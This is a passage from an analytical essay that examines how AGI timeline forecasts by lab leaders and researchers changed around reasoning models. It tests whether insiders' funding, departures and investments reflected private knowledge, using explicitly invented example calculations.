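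His statements in January 2025 were stronger. 80,000 Hours reports him saying that a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years, by January 2027 or January 2028. Those dates are later than 2026, but "quite likely" is much stronger than "could". Both statements could fit the same forecast, if it gave a small chance of success in 2026 and better than even odds by early 2028. He also said that month that he was more confident than ever. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February, so by January he had presumably seen the company's own results. In 2023 he had thought of reinforcement learning as a fallback if bigger models stopped improving, and it was now working before he needed it.

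Hassabis appears to have changed his forecast the most. In autumn 2024 he reportedly said that AGI could be as little as ten years away, or 2034. By January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, he thought it was probably three to five years away, or between early 2028 and early 2030. Altman's dates for superintelligence barely changed over the same months. One would expect a large revision at a competitor and a small one at OpenAI if OpenAI's leaders had already allowed for reasoning models.

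However, his answer to Patel in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, had already pointed to both 2034 and 2030. Because 2030 is the late end of his January range, comparing only the "ten years" with the "three to five" exaggerates the change, giving a shift of four to six years. Google had also released its first experimental reasoning model in December, so he was reacting to his own company's success as well as OpenAI's. He probably shortened his forecast by perhaps a year or two, and the contrast with Altman is weak evidence for foreknowledge.

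### Why outsiders shortened their forecasts and then lengthened them

In January 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, described how opinion outside the companies had changed. He said that short timelines "swept the AI world" after o1 and o3, but that in the second half of 2025 people's forecasts became longer than they had been before reasoning models appeared.

At the start of 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in July 2031. A year later they expected it in November 2033, so the horizon had grown from six and a half years to almost eight. Wiblin gives no Metaculus figure for September 2024, so his account of the earlier shortening rests on what he saw and heard. He adds that the excitement exceeded what people believed. The scenario *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo's group in 2025, has AI taking over AI research in 2027, but its writers expected a superhuman coder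 about a year and a half later than in the scenario. Kokotajlo had not brought his own date forward when o1 came out, as one would expect if he had already counted on it.

Wiblin's main explanation for the reversal is that the skill reasoning models gained from checkable mathematics and code didn't carry over to messier work, though many people had hoped it would. That hope had a precedent, since training models to follow instructions had improved them at almost everything users asked for. During 2025, reasoning models became much better at mathematics and coding, but this didn't teach them to book a flight or organise an event.

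An extension of the earlier arithmetic shows how forecasts could end up longer than where they started. Suppose someone gave longer thinking a 50% chance of working, with A at 60% and B at 10%. Before the release, their chance of AGI by some date was 35%. Let A itself be an average of two cases, 90% if the skill carries over to messy work and 30% if it doesn't, each equally likely. Then

- before o1: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%
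- after o1: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%
- after the skill fails to carry over: 30%

These numbers are invented, but someone who held them would have been right to shorten their timeline in late 2024 and, a year later, to make it longer than it was originally.

A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that the experience had lengthened his timeline too, because it had nearly ruled out one path to very rapid progress. Shlegeris believes that people at OpenAI knew the limits of scaling reinforcement learning well before the public did. If he is right, some of them may have been lengthening their forecasts while outsiders were still excited about o3.

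#### The cost of thinking

Wiblin also gave two reasons based on compute. First, he thought more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer, a gain developers could not repeat. The world had enough chips to raise thinking time from zero to a minute, but not to give every question 100 minutes. Second, training took a lot of compute. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated that reinforcement learning for reasoning might be only a millionth as efficient as pretraining, because a model can write hundreds of pages and learn only whether its final answer was right.

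Both arguments have weakened since. In a February 2026 update, Wiblin noted that Ord's estimate rested on thin data from early models, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded that July, he cited Redwood Research's finding that AI cost about 3% as much as a person on METR's software tasks, even as the tasks got longer. The models were writing far longer chains of thought mainly because people were giving them bigger jobs. At 3%, a user could pay for about 30 times as much thinking before the model cost as much as a person.

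Opinion shifted again in December 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 convinced many programmers that they could leave an AI agent alone with a substantial project. Wiblin's best explanation is that more scaling and more reinforcement learning made errors at each step rare enough for long tasks to succeed. Aschenbrenner had called this the brute-force route in 2024. In January, Wiblin would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he could imagine it. He estimated that his forecast had moved by about a year overall and thought this was typical of people who follow the field closely.

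Measured progress was steadier than the forecasts. Wiblin reports that Epoch AI's index of model capabilities began to rise two to three times faster in September 2024. In January he had dated the acceleration to April 2024, before any reasoning model was public, so it is uncertain exactly when it began. But the faster trend continued through late 2025, while forecasters were moving their AGI dates later. A change in someone's forecast can therefore reflect the mood around them more than new evidence, as may also have happened inside the companies in 2023.

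### The forecasts of late 2026

Hassabis's forecast date for AGI hardly moved between January 2025 and October 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), he said "I'm updating nearer and nearer" and expected AGI within two to three years, which means by October 2028 or, at the latest, October 2029. The midpoint of those two dates is April 2029, while the midpoint of his January 2025 range was January 2029. The wait he expected had shortened by about a year and a half, slightly less than the 21 months that had passed.

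Legg's date of 2028 has not changed. In October 2023 he gave a 50% chance by then. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that he put the chance at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate.

Going from 50% to 65% is a bigger change than it looks, because three years had passed without AGI. Suppose that half of Legg's original 50% covered the period up to November 2026. Once that period had ended without AGI, he should have given the remaining time

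25 / (100 − 25) ≈ 33%

if he had learned nothing else. To reach 65% from there, he would need evidence almost four times as likely if AGI was close as if it wasn't. The split is invented, but the point holds for anyone whose date stays fixed as it approaches. Legg must have seen good news since 2023, and reasoning models were probably part of it.

People with longer timelines moved more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. As recently as July, Wiblin had found an AI's solution to a famous geometry problem too ambiguous to change his timeline.

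Erdil was the most sceptical of the three forecasters who debated in late 2023. On Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation.

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Forecast in late 2026 | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | October 2023: 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 | None, but more confident |
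| Hassabis | January 2025: AGI probably in 2028 to 2030 | AGI by late 2028 or late 2029 | Almost none |
| Patel | Early 2026: superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Several years earlier |
| Erdil | Late 2023: AI able to do 99% of remote jobs in about 2063 | Full automation in 2040 | About 23 years earlier |

Erdil's forecast of 2063 could move earlier by more years than Legg's forecast of 2028, so comparing the changes in years exaggerates the difference between them. Erdil's forecast still changed more as a share of the time left. In late 2026, his 2023 forecast would have meant waiting another 37 years, but he now expects to wait about 14. Legg's would have meant waiting about one more year, and he still expects that.

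This pattern matches the revision test's prediction, since Legg had expected models to learn slow, deliberate thinking and Erdil had doubted that forecasts based on compute captured what mattered. But the timing suggests that o1 itself did little to change Erdil's mind. In April 2025, seven months after o1's release, Patel's podcast published an interview with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu titled *AGI is still 30 years away*. That points to about 2055, so most of Erdil's revision came after the interview, and Patel's came later still. Both seem to have reacted much more to what AI eventually became able to do than to the discovery that a new training method worked.

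Legg worked for a competitor without access to OpenAI's results, and his forecast date stayed the same before and after the release. If someone at OpenAI also kept the same date through 2024, they may have seen the results in advance, but they could equally have kept it for the same reasons Legg did.

### Being right about the date

The forecasts made in 2023 seem much more plausible in December 2026 than they did a year earlier. In late 2025, many people thought AGI by 2027 or 2028 had become unlikely, but the head of Google DeepMind and one of its co-founders now expect AGI within about three years. This shift doesn't change the reasons people had for their forecasts in 2023.

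Accuracy would be evidence of foreknowledge only if people who had seen the results before the release forecast better than people who hadn't. If AGI arrives in 2027, Legg will have been right with a forecast he published in 2009 and traces back to about 2001. Someone who heard about Q* in November 2023 and concluded that AGI would come in 2025 would have been wrong, even though private knowledge caused that forecast. So far there is no sign that people who had seen the results forecast better, since Legg and Amodei gave dates at least as early as OpenAI's leaders did, and their dates have held up about as well.

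The path to AGI won't settle the question either. Even if developers reach it mainly through reinforcement learning on chains of thought, that won't show that the confident forecasters of 2023 knew that this method would work. Kokotajlo described longer thinking in 2021 without having seen it work. Amodei expected most of the progress to come from bigger models, and he could be right about the year even if reasoning training contributes more than he expected.

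## Money, jobs and compute as evidence of belief

In 2023 and 2024, people and companies with access to unreleased AI research raised billions of dollars, planned huge data centres, gave up shares and started new firms. These decisions help show whether they believed what they said about how close AGI was, because people usually lose more by acting on a wrong forecast than by giving one in an interview.

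But even an expensive decision doesn't reveal a forecast directly. Suppose a project costs c, and is worth G if AGI arrives in time and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives that a probability of p should pay if

p × G > c, or p > c / G

If AGI would make a $100 billion data centre worth $2 trillion (an invented figure), a 5% chance of AGI is enough for the investment to break even. Someone whose median date for AGI is 2050 could make that investment.

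### Anthropic's pitch to investors

In 2023, TechCrunch reported on a document in which Anthropic sought up to $5 billion over two years. Anthropic told investors that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

The years Anthropic gave investors were nearly the same as those Amodei gave Patel in public that August for a model that could pass for a well-educated person. If incentives had driven the company's forecasts, investors should have heard earlier dates than everyone else.

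The claim about an unbeatable lead could be true without AGI, though. A newcomer might spend $10 billion to match the best model, and the leader could then cut its prices or release an improvement it had been holding back. Few investors would pay for a second attempt. The document shows that Anthropic expected rapid gains from expensive training runs, but the publicly quoted passages don't mention reasoning. It had leaked by September 2023, before Brown became convinced at OpenAI.

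Companies also write investor documents to persuade. Some people who had discussed strategy with Amodei came away thinking that Anthropic would avoid releasing the best model on the market. That could be consistent with what Anthropic told investors if it meant to train the best models and keep them private, but the emphasis differed between the two audiences.

An earlier decision is better evidence because Anthropic gave up the chance to release first. According to one of its engineers, the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022 but held it back because it didn't think it could release it safely. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and captured the market. Anthropic told this story afterwards, and it makes the company look good. Still, the decision suggests that Anthropic took rapid progress seriously before the public did, though it doesn't indicate when the company expected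 AGI.

### The $100 billion cluster

On 29 March 2024, Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati of The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI executives were planning a supercomputer called Stargate, which would contain millions of AI chips and cost up to $100 billion. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) adds that Stargate was the last of five phases and would launch in 2028, and that the companies were then in the middle of the third.

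Microsoft had spent several hundred million dollars on the clusters that trained GPT-4, according to *Is Microsoft's $100 billion 'Stargate' OpenAI supercomputer AI's 'Star Wars' moment?* (Kahn, 2024). If that means $300 million, the $100 billion planned for Stargate was about 330 times as much, or 2.5 orders of magnitude more. Sceptics in the article argued that only AGI could justify such a sum, and that the investment would prove foolish because AGI was more than ten years away.

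Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, however, suggests that Microsoft was not sure AGI would arrive by 2027. Microsoft could sell OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI. If Microsoft had been sure that would happen by 2027, it would have had little reason to pay for a cluster that opened in 2028. As Kahn notes, Microsoft had to hope that the cluster would produce a very capable model that still fell short of AGI.

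Microsoft had not committed the money either. One source said Microsoft's decision would depend on whether OpenAI could greatly improve its AI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly plan to build a $100 billion AI supercomputer*. A plan is weaker evidence of belief than actual spending because a company may not follow through. OpenAI, for example, did not keep its promise of compute to the Superalignment team.

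The companies could have used the chips for pretraining, reinforcement learning or answering users, so the plan doesn't show which method the executives were counting on. The Decoder reports that some OpenAI executives wanted the extra servers so that existing models could write training data for better ones. Reasoning training uses model-written text, but so do other methods. It is also unclear whether the companies added the fifth phase before or after the autumn 2023 results.

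The sums grew after o1 came out. In January 2025, The New Atlantis recounts, OpenAI, Oracle and two other firms committed $500 billion over four years to a new project, also named Stargate. The earlier plan might have cost roughly $115 billion, less than a quarter as much. OpenAI's success with reasoning may have encouraged the larger commitment, but the new project also had different backers and scope.

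### Departures from OpenAI

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The ban lasted for life, and anyone who declined to sign could lose all the shares they had already earned, according to a Vox passage quoted by Willison. TIME reports that Kokotajlo's shares were worth about $2 million. He estimated that they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, so the rest would have been at most about $350,000.

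According to Altman, the company never cancelled anyone's shares under this clause (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). But when Kokotajlo refused, he couldn't have known that the company wouldn't cancel his. His willingness to lose the money is strong evidence that he was sincere.

The refusal is weaker evidence about his timeline. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, a concern that matters more to someone who expects AGI soon. But his median forecast had been 2027 since December 2022, and he described his loss of trust in the company's leaders as gradual. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its research, so he couldn't have said whether reasoning results had alarmed him.

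Other safety researchers left in the same months. William Saunders resigned in February, and Fortune (2024) reported that Leike quit in May immediately after Sutskever announced his own departure. All of them left after the first strong reasoning results, but also after OpenAI's board fired and rehired Altman, which happened in the same month that the press reported Q*. They might have left because they had seen something frightening in the research, but the firing was also an obvious reason to lose faith in the company.

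Sutskever had helped to fire Altman, so he also had a personal reason to leave. On 19 June 2024 he announced Safe Superintelligence, which he founded with Daniel Gross, who once led Apple's AI work, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that he said the company "will not do anything else" until it had built a safe superintelligence. Associated Press' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* quotes the founders' promise to keep the work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

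A company with no other product has to reach superintelligence before its investors lose patience, which suggests Sutskever thought it was feasible within perhaps ten or fifteen years. But he gave no date, and insulation from commercial pressure would also suit someone who expected a long wait.

Sutskever's choice of method is more informative. Neowin (2024) quotes him saying that the company would succeed through "revolutionary breakthroughs produced by a small cracked team". He had contributed to o1 and presumably knew how well it worked. If he had thought OpenAI only needed to scale it up, going to a small company with far less compute would have been strange. He may have chosen the phrase to attract recruits, but it suggests that he thought important discoveries were still needed.

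### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner started an investment firm and named it Situational Awareness, after his essays. According to The New Atlantis, he launched it alongside the essays in June 2024, but kiankyars (2026), who analysed the firm's public filings, found the date September 2024 on its homepage. Daniel Gross, one of the fund's first large investors, also co-founded Sutskever's company, which shows how small this circle was.

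Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, describes Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays as the basis for his fund's investments, which then stood at $1.5 billion. Fortune (2026) found that the fund favoured electricity and computing capacity over the companies that build models. Its largest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F*, in early 2026 the fund also held options, covering about $8.5 billion of shares, that would gain value if AI chip stocks fell.

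These positions pay off if demand for power and data centres grows faster than other investors expect. AGI in 2027 might cause that, but so might a long boom in ordinary AI products. Training models and running them for longer on each question both use electricity, so the fund could profit from either.

Aschenbrenner's fund grew to more than $20 billion by June 2026, with gains of over 1,000% since its launch, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*. Fortune (2026) later put it at $45 billion, with three to four dollars borrowed for every dollar of capital. When some of its main stocks fell by about 30% in late July, Aschenbrenner spent the week trying to keep the fund afloat. With that much debt, a 30% fall across the whole portfolio would have wiped out 120% to 150% of its capital. An investor can be right about AGI and still go bankrupt on such a bet, so the fund's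 gains and losses are not a good test of his forecast.

| Act | Date | Does it imply a short timeline? | Bigger training runs or reasoning? | Before the strong results of autumn 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's investor document | By September 2023 | Partly, since it expects a decisive lead by 2025 or 2026 | Bigger runs | Yes |
| The cluster plan | Reported March 2024 | Weakly, since the machine would open in 2028 | Could be either | Unknown |
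| Kokotajlo risks his shares | April 2024 | Yes, but one he already held | Neither | No |
| Sutskever founds Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Probably, without a date | New discoveries | No |
| Aschenbrenner's fund | June to September 2024 | Yes, for AI spending | Could be either | No |

Only the investor document clearly predates the results, and it comes from a company that didn't have them. The three later acts were by individuals who already expected rapid progress in 2023.

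### Forecasts and funding rounds

A short timeline can help a company attract investors, recruits who want to work on something historic, and politicians' attention. In NDTV's *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argues that Altman's talk of imminent AGI helps make regulation look too slow to be useful. Olson also points out that Altman had just admitted he once chose a "totally random" date for AGI, 2025, which was ten years after OpenAI's founding.

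Ordinary staff can profit too. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* reports that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in one sale, an average of up to $11 million each. Junior researchers who own shares therefore have a financial stake in bold forecasts, even if they never speak to an investor.

If fundraising drove the forecasts, the boldest ones should come shortly before a funding round. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in January 2023, and OpenAI's next big round closed on 2 October 2024. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites press reports that date OpenAI's following round, of $40 billion, to 31 March 2025 and an Anthropic round to 3 March 2025. Amazon announced earlier investments in Anthropic in September 2023 and November 2024.

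| Forecast | Next large investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023: superintelligence conceivable within ten years | October 2024 | 16 months |
| OpenAI, July 2023: superintelligence possible this decade | October 2024 | 15 months |
| Amodei, August 2023: a model that seems well educated in two to three years | September 2023 | Under two months |
| Altman, March 2024: remarkable systems by about 2030 | October 2024 | Over six months |
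| Amodei, April 2024: safety level 4 between 2025 and 2028 | November 2024 | About seven months |
| Schulman, May 2024: AI replaces him in about five years | October 2024 | Over four months |
| Altman, 23 September 2024: superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | October 2024 | Nine days |
| Amodei, October 2024: powerful AI as early as 2026 | November 2024 | About six weeks |
| Altman, January 2025: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | March 2025 | About 12 weeks |
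| Amodei, January 2025: a "country of geniuses" quite likely in two to three years | March 2025 | One to two months |

Only one of the six forecasts made before o1-preview came within three months of the next investment, compared with all four later ones. Fundraising may have influenced how emphatically executives spoke in late 2024, but it poorly explains the timing of OpenAI's earlier statements.

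Even the later pattern is weak evidence. All but about 11 days between o1-preview's release and 3 March 2025 fell within the three months before an Anthropic investment, so almost any forecast Amodei made in that period would have come shortly before one. The forecasts also followed o1 and o3, which gave executives new evidence at the same time as they needed money. Altman published his essay nine days before OpenAI's October round, by which time investors had probably settled most of the terms.

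The New Republic makes a similar comparison for 2026, when Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers. It calls the essay a pitch deck as well as a warning. But a round of that size usually takes longer than 17 days to negotiate, so the essay probably didn't prompt it. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May, when The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026) reported annualised revenue of $47 billion. Investors in 2023 had no such sales to examine and had to rely much more on the company's predictions.

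Announced rounds also miss much of the fundraising. In early 2024, according to The Decoder, Altman was reportedly talking to investors about a worldwide network of chip factories. He had a strong incentive to promise AGI soon, but in his interview with Fridman that March he called the question of when it would arrive poorly formed. Google DeepMind doesn't hold its own funding rounds because Google owns it, yet Legg's forecast of 2028 was only a year later than Kokotajlo's median and a year earlier than Schulman's.

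### Warnings from people who left

Purely financial motives also don't easily explain why some people acted against their own financial interests. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, and Aschenbrenner turned down shares worth nearly a million dollars. Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed a letter asking for a protected "right to warn" the public. According to TIME, the letter said that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, a claim unlikely to raise the share prices of the signers' employers.

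People who leave AI labs can acquire new incentives. Aschenbrenner had a fund to promote, Sutskever needed investors, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. Short timelines brought all three attention. But these incentives came too late to explain Kokotajlo's 2022 median forecast of 2027, or the line about AGI by 2027 or 2028 that Aschenbrenner says he wrote at OpenAI in 2023. The incentives may explain why these people repeated their forecasts so prominently.

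Warnings from people who stay at AI companies are harder to interpret. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (June 2026) reported that Anthropic had suggested a slowdown in AI development days after filing confidentially to go public. Critics call this "doom marketing". Anthropic would slow down only if its competitors around the world agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, so the suggestion committed it to little unless governments acted. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling it "absurd" to race ahead whatever the consequences, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He could be sincere and still keep working, because a company that stops alone may fall behind.

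### Why colleagues agree

Selection can produce widespread agreement inside a company without secret results or dishonesty. Suppose 5% of AI researchers expect AGI within five years, and that they are ten times as likely as others to join a company founded to build it. Their share of its staff would be

(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 34%

The numbers above are invented to illustrate a process that does happen. Anthropic recruited partly through effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about advanced AI, and some of its early investors also came from that movement. One engineer joined Anthropic after getting advice from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that also publishes on AGI timelines.

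Colleagues then read the same papers and talk to one another, so each additional opinion adds less. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, their combined forecast is worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 100 employees' forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two independent forecasts. A survey showing that nearly everyone at OpenAI expected AGI by 2030 would then be little better evidence than two independent experts who agreed.

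Departures can also change a company's average forecast without anyone changing their mind. If 50 of 100 employees expect AGI by 2030 and 20 of them leave, the share falls from 50% to about 38% (30 of 80). The researchers who left OpenAI in early 2024 included some with very short timelines. Their departure could have hidden a shift toward shorter timelines among those who stayed and had seen the reasoning results.

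Selection doesn't explain every insider's concern about AI. In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, published around the release of Claude 2 in July 2023, Jared Kaplan says that many recruits arrived thinking AI was important but were sceptical of long-term dangers. They became worried after they saw how capable the company's models were and how fast they were improving. Kaplan had an interest in making those models sound impressive, and he doesn't say whether the recruits changed their dates for AGI. But he was speaking more than a year before the release of o1-preview, and he doesn't mention a new way to reason as a cause of their worry.
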